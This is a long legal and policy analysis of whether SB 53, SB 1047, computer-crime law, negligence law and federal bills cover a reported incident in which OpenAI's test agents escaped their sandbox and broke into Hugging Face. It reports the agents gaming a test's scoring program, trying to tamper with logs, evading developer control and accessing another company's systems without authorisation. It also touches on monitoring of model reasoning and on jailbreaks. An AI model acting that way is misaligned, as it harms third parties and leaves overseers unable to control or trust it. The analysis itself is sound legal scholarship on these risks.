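SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

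Two of the four types of critical safety incident, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, are easy to rule out because they count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but it therefore does not matter what they could have reached from there. Without the injury requirement, the incident would clearly have counted as loss of control.

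Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is a closer match. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, so the incident fits two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But it falls short on scale, because the clean-up at Hugging Face cannot have cost anything like $1 billion. The state could have argued that only the risk has to be that large, and that any harm resulting from it is reportable. Snow's answer suggests that his office either reads the law more narrowly or saw no risk of a billion-dollar loss.

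The remaining category is deception used to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, which is reportable even without harm if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Greenblatt says that the agents worked for days on tricking the program that scored the test, and tried to tamper with logs. Whether they succeeded does not seem to matter, because the statute refers to using deception, not to fooling anyone. OpenAI could reply that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor, but that is a weak answer about the logs, which a developer keeps to find out what its models have done.

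OpenAI's better argument is that agents trying to cheat on a test do not demonstrate a materially increased risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. The state could respond that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The office's conclusion is defensible, but the office reached it early. METR and Redwood published their report more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs.

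#### The exclusion for evaluations

Some press coverage gave a different reason. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also describes the reporting rules as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

The reporting exclusion in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) appears only in the deception category and covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to get around its controls. For example, a developer that plants a fake monitoring system to see whether a model will switch it off need not report that the model did so. OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The controls around the test existed to keep the agents in,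 and getting past them was not part of the exercise, though OpenAI might argue that a hacking test invites a model to defeat any control it meets.

The exclusion does not affect the other three categories. If the agents had shut down a hospital and killed a patient, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control even though it happened during a test. The law also clearly covers models used only inside a company, because the state must ask on its reporting form whether an incident involved internal use. SB 53 therefore has the right scope but sets the threshold for harm too high.

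The mistake points to the wrong remedy. Deleting the exclusion would not have made the Hugging Face incident clearly reportable, but it would have been if the loss-of-control category did not require injury.

The attorney general might also be able to act under SB 53 without a reportable incident. If OpenAI's published framework promised monitoring that the company did not carry out on these tests, that failure could be a violation. But nobody outside the company can easily check this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

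### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several things could trigger it. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement, since the break-in fits two of the bill's incident types, autonomous behaviour and a critical failure of controls.

The incident would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. For several days, agents that nobody was controlling held another company's credentials, and the danger was surely greater then than before. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing risk without increasing it, but that seems unconvincing.

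The bill's 72-hour reporting deadline might have started with the unauthorised internet access in late May. If that access was already reportable, California would have heard about it more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could more easily have denied at that stage that the risk of critical harm had increased, and a report alone would not have stopped the agents. But a company that had just told the attorney general about escaping agents would probably think harder before restarting the same kind of test.

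Wiener's claim is weaker on penalties, which depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Copied data and exposed credentials might not qualify.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to compulsory audits and a duty to take additional measures against loss of control. Its best-known safeguard, the ability to shut a model down, would have added little because OpenAI could already have stopped the evaluation at any time. On 27 June its staff considered doing so and decided against it. The bill would also have required developers to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, which might have been more useful that day.

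### Did anyone intend the break-in?

A person who did what the agents did would have committed a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. OpenAI's employees meant the agents to attack test software inside a sandbox, and there is no evidence that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents cannot be defendants, so nobody who could be prosecuted clearly had the intent the offence requires.

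Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user is guilty and the agent is a tool, as in the directed attack. If a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court might ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as the user's knowing act. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, intent will be much harder to prove. The firm adds that this last conclusion assumes no earlier incidents. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis, and OpenAI's case involved both.

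#### The recklessness clause

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) try to avoid the problem by turning to another clause of the Act, which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a highly capable model on a hacking task could be reckless if its safeguards are disabled and it has some connection to outside networks.

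The conduct could well be reckless, but under the clause recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Damage would also be hard to prove, because the Act defines it as impairing data or a system, and the agents mainly copied data. Obtaining information, the offence that best describes what happened to Hugging Face, has no recklessness version.

Both precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on have the same limitation. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but a design error made it multiply so fast that it crashed machines at universities, military sites and research centres around the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove only that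 he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

The Morris worm resembles the OpenAI agents in that both kept going without further instructions and did more than anyone wanted. The case therefore rules out one possible defence, that a program's maker is not responsible for what the program does on its own. But Morris wanted his worm to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. That case is no closer to OpenAI's situation, because the carmaker meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

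#### What the warnings prove

A prosecutor would do better to rely on the warnings. By 5 July, OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet without permission, received an alert about suspicious activity and suffered an outage that the agents caused. It then restarted the tests with reduced safeguards. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI restarted them knowing what its agents would do, and so could hardly call the result an accident.

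OpenAI has several answers. Its security team repaired the known weaknesses before restarting, which suggests that it did not expect another escape. The company says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that a different team had noticed in May. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's various employees knew, but courts have been less willing to combine separate people's knowledge to establish intent. Knowing that agents had reached the internet also differs from knowing that they would attack another company. That last answer would be much weaker if employees already knew in early July about the German website.

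The prosecutor could also allege wilful blindness, which the law treats as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI did not run its usual monitors on these tests, but that gap counts as a deliberate step only if someone left it to avoid finding out.

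Even proof of knowledge might not be enough. In 1986 Congress changed the mental state required for unauthorised access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly because it did not want to punish people who stumble into someone else's files. The warnings are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was reckless about access, which the Act does not punish, but weak evidence that it intended any unauthorised access. The published evidence could be incomplete on this point because, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

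British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of causing real cyber harm. Such an offence would cover misalignment, complementing Krook's proposed crime of bypassing a model's guardrails, which covers misuse. But developers learn what their models can do by running dangerous tests, so a broad offence could punish the companies that test most thoroughly. An offence of continuing after a clear warning would carry less of that risk.

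The same evidence will be more damaging to the next company. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, wrote after Anthropic's disclosure that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in this position to have trouble claiming that it did not know of the risk. Such knowledge would help to prove negligence or recklessness anywhere, but under the American Act a prosecutor would still have to prove intention, not just foresight.

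### Inferring intent from what a model does

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts look for the missing mental state in the AI system's observable features. Courts would use how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as an indication of the standard of care. They would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and systems involved had influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility among the developer, anyone who modified the model, the business that deployed it and the user. The system's behaviour would be evidence about the people behind it, and the system would not become a legal person.

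One of their examples shows why they think courts need this. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but later charged the safety driver. When the law cannot assign fault to a machine, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. At OpenAI, that person might be whoever was on call on 27 June.

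The Hugging Face agents left far more evidence than a car does, because OpenAI could read their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If an employee had written that, it would be important evidence at trial. Other agents saw the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. A court would have to decide which of the 1,200 agents' reasoning represented the model, and it is not obvious that any single agent's did. A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable guide to why it acts. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words like "believed" only to report what a reasoning trace contains, not to make claims about a mind.

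Anthropic's three incidents show a bigger problem with using the method to prove intent. Judged by their reasoning, Opus 4.7 continued with full knowledge, Mythos 5 explained away what it had noticed, and the research model made an honest mistake and stopped when it found out. A criminal court would treat three people who behaved in these ways very differently from one another. But Anthropic made much the same mistake each time, relying on a test environment it wrongly thought was sealed. If the model's apparent state of mind determined the company's guilt, the same human error would be a crime in one case and not in another.

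Mukherjee and Chang's framework is more convincing as a way to prove carelessness. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. This connects the agents' behaviour to training that people at the company ran and could have checked. It supports a claim that those people should have expected the agents to look for forbidden shortcuts, but not that they wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

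Treating a model's reasoning as evidence of guilt could also weaken safety monitoring. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer that could be convicted on the basis of its models' written reasoning would have a reason to train the models to write innocent-sounding reasoning, or to keep less of it. OpenAI says its monitors work by reading such reasoning, so the evidence that would help a prosecutor after an incident might also help prevent another one.

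### What a hacked company could claim

A civil claim does not always require intent, so Hugging Face would have better prospects than a prosecutor. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue only over a violation of the Act, so a claim under it would still have to show intentional access. Courts may be more flexible about this in civil cases. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over an AI shopping agent that kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. According to Alston & Bird, the court granted a preliminary injunction without asking whether a person had directed each visit, although the order is on hold during an appeal. That case differs from Hugging Face's because Perplexity knew where its agent was going. Nobody had told OpenAI to keep its agents out of Hugging Face's systems, because nobody at Hugging Face knew the agents had entered them.

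Negligence is the more natural claim, and Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI breached its duty of care. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under Judge Hand's formula, using a precaution that a company already has is a very small burden. OpenAI could answer that it has since improved the system with the benefit of hindsight, and that the July version might have missed the signs.

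OpenAI could also defend its decision to reduce the safeguards, because a company has to remove some of them to measure the most a model can do. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. A jury could accept OpenAI's reason for reducing the safeguards and still find it careless, since measuring a model's full ability was a reason to make the sandbox stronger and watch it more closely. California's AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents' autonomy frees it from liability.

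The main obstacle is the type of loss, because negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial harm. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised parts of its system, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. It would argue that the agents damaged its property by corrupting its systems, while OpenAI would call the costs of this work ordinary business expenses. No human intruder committed an intentional wrong either, so this is the "remedial black hole" that Ramakrishnan describes.

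The other victims would find it even harder to prove a loss. A company whose database Claude entered unnoticed may have had no expenses until Anthropic called. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the company might not have sued anyone, because it would not have known about the intrusion. A defendant could also ask a jury to reduce the damages because the victim's own security was poor. Anthropic says Claude needed only basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

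Product liability adds little. The research model was never for sale, and Ramakrishnan has concluded that this kind of claim would fail. GPT-5.6 Sol is a product, and its agents copied some of the private data, so Hugging Face could try suing over the data they copied. OpenAI would respond that it didn't sell the sandbox version, which had reduced safeguards.

A lawsuit may also be unlikely in practice because the two companies have cooperated. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined OpenAI's programme giving trusted defenders access to powerful models, and its chief executive said he was grateful for the collaboration. Companies in the same industry can settle such matters privately, in which case no court explains what the law requires.

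### California's investigation and the proposed amendment

California has other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta has opened an investigation into the breach. Bonta was among the officials who approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. He has also said he is watching whether the industry complies with consumer protection, data security and privacy laws.

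The agreement may prove more useful to Bonta than SB 53, because if OpenAI broke a promise in it, he would not need to show that anyone was injured or that a catastrophic risk had materialised. But it binds only OpenAI, so it gives him no similar power over Anthropic or Meta.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. Such an incident would be conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

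OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, and some people doubted its motives for changing its position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, an executive who thought smaller competitors might struggle to afford to comply with such rules. That may be true, but SB 53's main duties already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and an amendment could keep that limit.

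OpenAI's definition doesn't require injury or a minimum amount of damage, so it would cover the Hugging Face break-in and at least the more serious of Anthropic's incidents. But the conduct must both get past security controls and threaten confidential information. The definition would therefore exclude an agent that escaped from a test and disabled a factory without reading any files, and probably also the agent that invented identities to get malicious code accepted. Both are at least as worrying as a search for test answers. A simpler amendment would make any loss of control reportable if a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system or damages it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

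Neither version would do much about misuse, because the monitoring duty covers models in development, which outsiders usually cannot jailbreak. A developer would still have no duty to report a foiled plot to use its model to build a weapon.

No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, and Mission Local's later article treats the reporting rules as unchanged. The next session opens on 7 December. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

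### Prevention without blame

In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that lawmakers should not begin with guilt. They call the agents "deviant", meaning that they departed from rules, and avoid "criminal", which implies a guilty mind. They also find "misalignment" too narrow because it draws attention to the developer and its model and away from the other companies that could have stopped the agents.

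Their explanation comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal they cannot reach legitimately tend to find other means. The agents were in the same position, and they also had no accepted way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever correctly solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The remedies that follow from this explanation are to set tasks that can be done, reward agents for stopping when they are stuck, and guard the illegitimate routes.

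Lemieux and Abouzeid then distinguish who deserves blame or must pay from who can prevent the next incident, two questions that lawyers often treat as one. The first depends on what people knew and intended. They argue that only the second kind of responsibility can be assigned in advance. Developers, testing partners and the platforms that agents might attack would each have duties suited to what they control. Anthropic's incidents show why this is useful, because either company could have checked the connection in an afternoon, while blame for the misconfigured environment could be disputed for years.

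They also argue that an agent's conduct should be judged by the means it uses, not the outcome. The British institute's agent did no harm, but only because a stranger turned it down. SB 53 is mostly based on outcomes, which is why an attack on another company did not have to be reported. A rule based on means would depend on whether the agent had gone outside its permissions, hidden what it was doing or touched a third party's systems, and a developer could determine that on the first day.

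Lemieux and Abouzeid worked from incidents that somebody chose to disclose, and they present their theory as plausible, not proven. Their definition of deviance also depends on whose rules the agent broke. A jailbroken model breaks its developer's rules while following its user's, so their approach would also apply to misuse. But misuse usually involves a guilty person, and few people would want the law to stop at prevention in those cases.

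A statute also cannot completely separate prevention from blame. Once a law requires developers to monitor their tests, a victim's lawyer will use any failure to do so as evidence of negligence. Legislators who want franker incident reports can limit their use in lawsuits. In American aviation, for instance, federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still prove the facts by other means. A similar rule for AI incidents would protect investigations while still allowing victims to sue the company.

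OpenAI has since voluntarily adopted some prevention duties. For the most severe alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff could decide for themselves whether to pause. A legislature could make such a rule law without deciding what an AI agent intends, although someone would still have to check that the company follows it.

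## Federal action and bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

Congress could replace most of the state rules with one national law, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one of the first of several bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The Act would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for their likelihood of causing "adverse AI incidents". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the term covers loss-of-control scenarios, "scheming behavior", weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious erosions of civil liberties and competition.

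The bill therefore lists misalignment and misuse separately. Its forms of misalignment are loss of control and scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it. Weaponization by a foreign adversary is misuse, but that category would not cover an American who jailbroke a model to kill his neighbours. His attack might still count as loss of control, because the bill's definition includes a system that departs from its designers' rules, as any jailbroken model does. This overlap is harmless while the bill uses the definitions only to decide what to test for. If Congress attached a penalty to the same words, a developer could be penalized for every successful jailbreak.

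The testing requirement depends only on computing power, so it would apply in all three test cases if the models passed the threshold. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard for models to meet. The department would report its findings and propose a permanent system of oversight, which Congress would have to enact separately.

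### The export-control order of June 2026

In the meantime, the executive branch acted on its own, and its stated concern was misuse. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use the model to find weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. That account does not suggest that either model had done anything it wasn't asked to do.

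The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and both models were available again by 1 July.

Export controls depend on who receives a technology, so they could help prevent misuse. American law also treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. But nationality is a poor predictor of misuse, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The controls also would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later, because those agents ran on OpenAI's own systems and were dangerous regardless of who had access to them.

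An executive order that same month had set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice. LawAI, a research institute, concluded from the Fable episode that Congress needed to provide a transparent and legally sound way to deal with such risks.

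### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its effect on state laws and somewhat strengthening federal powers. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

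OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, called the intrusion "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

#### Cyber weapons and public availability

The bill copies SB 53's thresholds and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. The main change is the addition of cyber weapons to the weapons clause.

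This covers most versions of the directed attack, which SB 53 arguably misses if the criminal supervises the model closely. If a jailbroken model writes malicious software that shuts down a hospital, the model has helped the criminal make and release a cyber weapon, however closely he watched. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon". If he instead has the model log in with stolen passwords and switch off equipment using the hospital's own controls, a developer could argue that nobody used a weapon, and coverage would again depend on how closely he supervised the model.

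The weapon-help case falls under the same clause, but the bill requires help "that is not publicly available" instead of the "expert-level" help SB 53 requires. A developer could argue that help is publicly available if anyone can download a rival's model that gives it. Elsewhere the bill keeps SB 53's exclusion for information from a public source "other than a foundation model", so its drafters evidently did not want one model's availability to excuse another. A court would probably read the weapons clause the same way, but Congress could remove the doubt by repeating those words there.

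The conduct clause, which is nearly the same as California's, covers the undirected attack. The Yemeni group's guided rockets would still fall outside the definition because they are conventional weapons.

#### Loss of control without an injury

The FRONTIER Act would require any frontier developer to report lost control of a model or stolen model weights to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the incident occurred. Unlike California law, the bill would require these reports even if the incident caused no death or injury.

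The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore have been reportable if OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the term is better read in its ordinary sense, which covers agents that leave a closed test environment and spend days breaking into another company. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation at any time, so it could invoke the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. But that definition would make the reporting duty nearly useless, since few developers could report such a disaster in time. The bill's exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI, because it applies only to deception.

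The reporting period might have started well before the public disclosure. If OpenAI had reason to believe on 5 July, when its security team opened an incident, that it had lost control, its report was due on 8 July, around the time the attack on Hugging Face began.

Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking new language on containment after the intrusion and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

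As in California, a developer would not have to report misuse that hurts nobody, even if the police had to stop a plot to release a pathogen. It would have to report an agent that escaped, even if the agent did no damage. The government could argue that a jailbreak is also a loss of control, but a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked.

#### How much risk is acceptable

SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk to accept. The FRONTIER Act supplies a test, which applies only to the largest companies. Their safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In simple terms, a model passes if

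expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss.

The bill's test differs from Judge Hand's formula for negligence. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety programmes, Hand's formula favours the comprehensive one, which costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. Under the bill's test, a model with $10 billion of expected benefits passes with the basic programme, even though that programme leaves $2 billion of expected harm.

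The test is therefore weakest for the most useful models, which may also be the most dangerous. It does not distinguish misuse from misalignment. The same ability can count as both a benefit and a risk, since a model that is good at biology helps both vaccine researchers and terrorists. The bill also does not specify whether a developer's own profits count as benefits.

Two other rules weaken these objections. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and victims could still sue for negligence. A developer would no doubt show the jury its favourable assessment, but compliance with a regulation does not normally prove that a defendant took reasonable care.

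#### Auditors, fines and reports

The bill requires two kinds of outside review. A "large" developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework, as in Illinois. A "very large" developer must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer is "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

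The second review addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a company can pass by following a weak framework. The assessor must report at least every six months and also covers models that the company uses only internally. A company might therefore have to explain why it had not monitored a test of its agents or why its safeguards against jailbreaks were failing. The company has 14 days to respond to any recommended corrections, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The bill itself does not require the company to make the corrections, but the Under Secretary's rules could.

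The bill makes licensed assessors immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which claimants must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could therefore rarely sue an assessor that had carelessly approved a dangerous model. Without some protection, few firms would want to assess a product that could kill thousands, but immunity removes one reason to be careful. The government could still revoke a careless assessor's licence.

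A developer that breaks the reporting rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, with each day counting as a new violation. If OpenAI's report was due on 8 July and the company had told the government nothing until 21 July, the maximum penalty would have been about $13 million. Unlike SB 53's penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers, these would apply to every frontier developer.

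The bill would not give the Under Secretary power to subpoena documents or question employees. She could order an extra assessment after an incident, but only of a very large developer. The bill also does not protect whistleblowers.

#### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

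These orders would apply in both scenarios. After a jailbreak, the Secretary could restrict certain users' access, or restrict access until the developer installed specified safeguards. If an agent started attacking hospitals without being told to, the Secretary could suspend the model even if only the developer's staff used it. No one would have to show that a person intended the attack or that anyone had died.

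The government would still have to connect the danger to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The danger from agents looking for test answers might not meet that standard, so the Hugging Face intrusion would have been reportable but might not have justified an order. The bill's definition of an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending" is ambiguous, because every existing risk is present in some sense, and reading it that broadly would make the word "imminent" redundant.

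An order would bind the developer and people who knowingly work with it, and would cover modified copies of the model. It would not bind strangers who had already downloaded the weights and were acting alone. The European Commission faces the same practical limit on withdrawing a model.

The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore prevent a repeat of June's order if the government cited such a risk as its reason. A future administration might avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign competitors, though the bill also covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

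### Federal override of state law

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. Many Republicans want it to do this for AI so that companies don't have to follow different rules in each state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal those laws.

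Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date but covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the override's targets.

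In the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, the public would benefit from the exchange, because federal law would require a report and California's did not. States would also keep some influence, because their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

Ordinary tort law would still apply, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. A state could apparently also pass a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban would not concern any of the three subjects. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force too, because they cover disclosures by employees, not by the developer.

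The timing is more troubling because companies might have no duty to report an incident to anyone for several months. The override has no starting date, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The override would also remain in force if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for example because they violated developers' freedom of speech, unless the court decided that the two could not be separated.

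The bill's wording might give states a partial defence. It bars them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, but a summary from one sponsor's office is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole intended.

### The shutdown bill

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the most expensive AI systems to be able to shut those systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day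 for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million for defying an order.

Most of the triggers describe misaligned conduct and apply even if no harm results. They include resisting a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Another trigger is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which are far lower thresholds than the FRONTIER Act's. The undirected attack clearly qualifies.

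Read literally, the bill also covers the two misuse cases. It mentions "operators" and "users" separately, so a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is apparently a user. The jailbroken model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, so almost every jailbreak would count as a loss-of-control scenario. Homeland Security would then receive reports even of jailbreaks that only made a chatbot write insults, and it could order a shutdown in response to one.

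A court would probably avoid that result by relying on the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a chemical weapons statute to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob, although the statute's definition literally covered her conduct. Amending the bill would be safer. Roll Call reports that a federal cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents to cover, but the bill's text lets the agency revise only the definitions of the companies and the technology.

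#### The exclusion for tests

The AI Kill Switch bill might not apply to the incident that made it famous, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes Lieu's argument that Congress must act because advanced models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies.

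The government could reply that the agents' conduct was no longer part of the test once they escaped. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a sandbox that agents can escape is not controlled. Those are good arguments, but "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments. The exclusion also affects everything, while a similar one in SB 53 affects only deception. The printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters were probably thinking of tests that stay in the laboratory. They could fix the problem by excluding a test only as long as the system affects nothing outside it.

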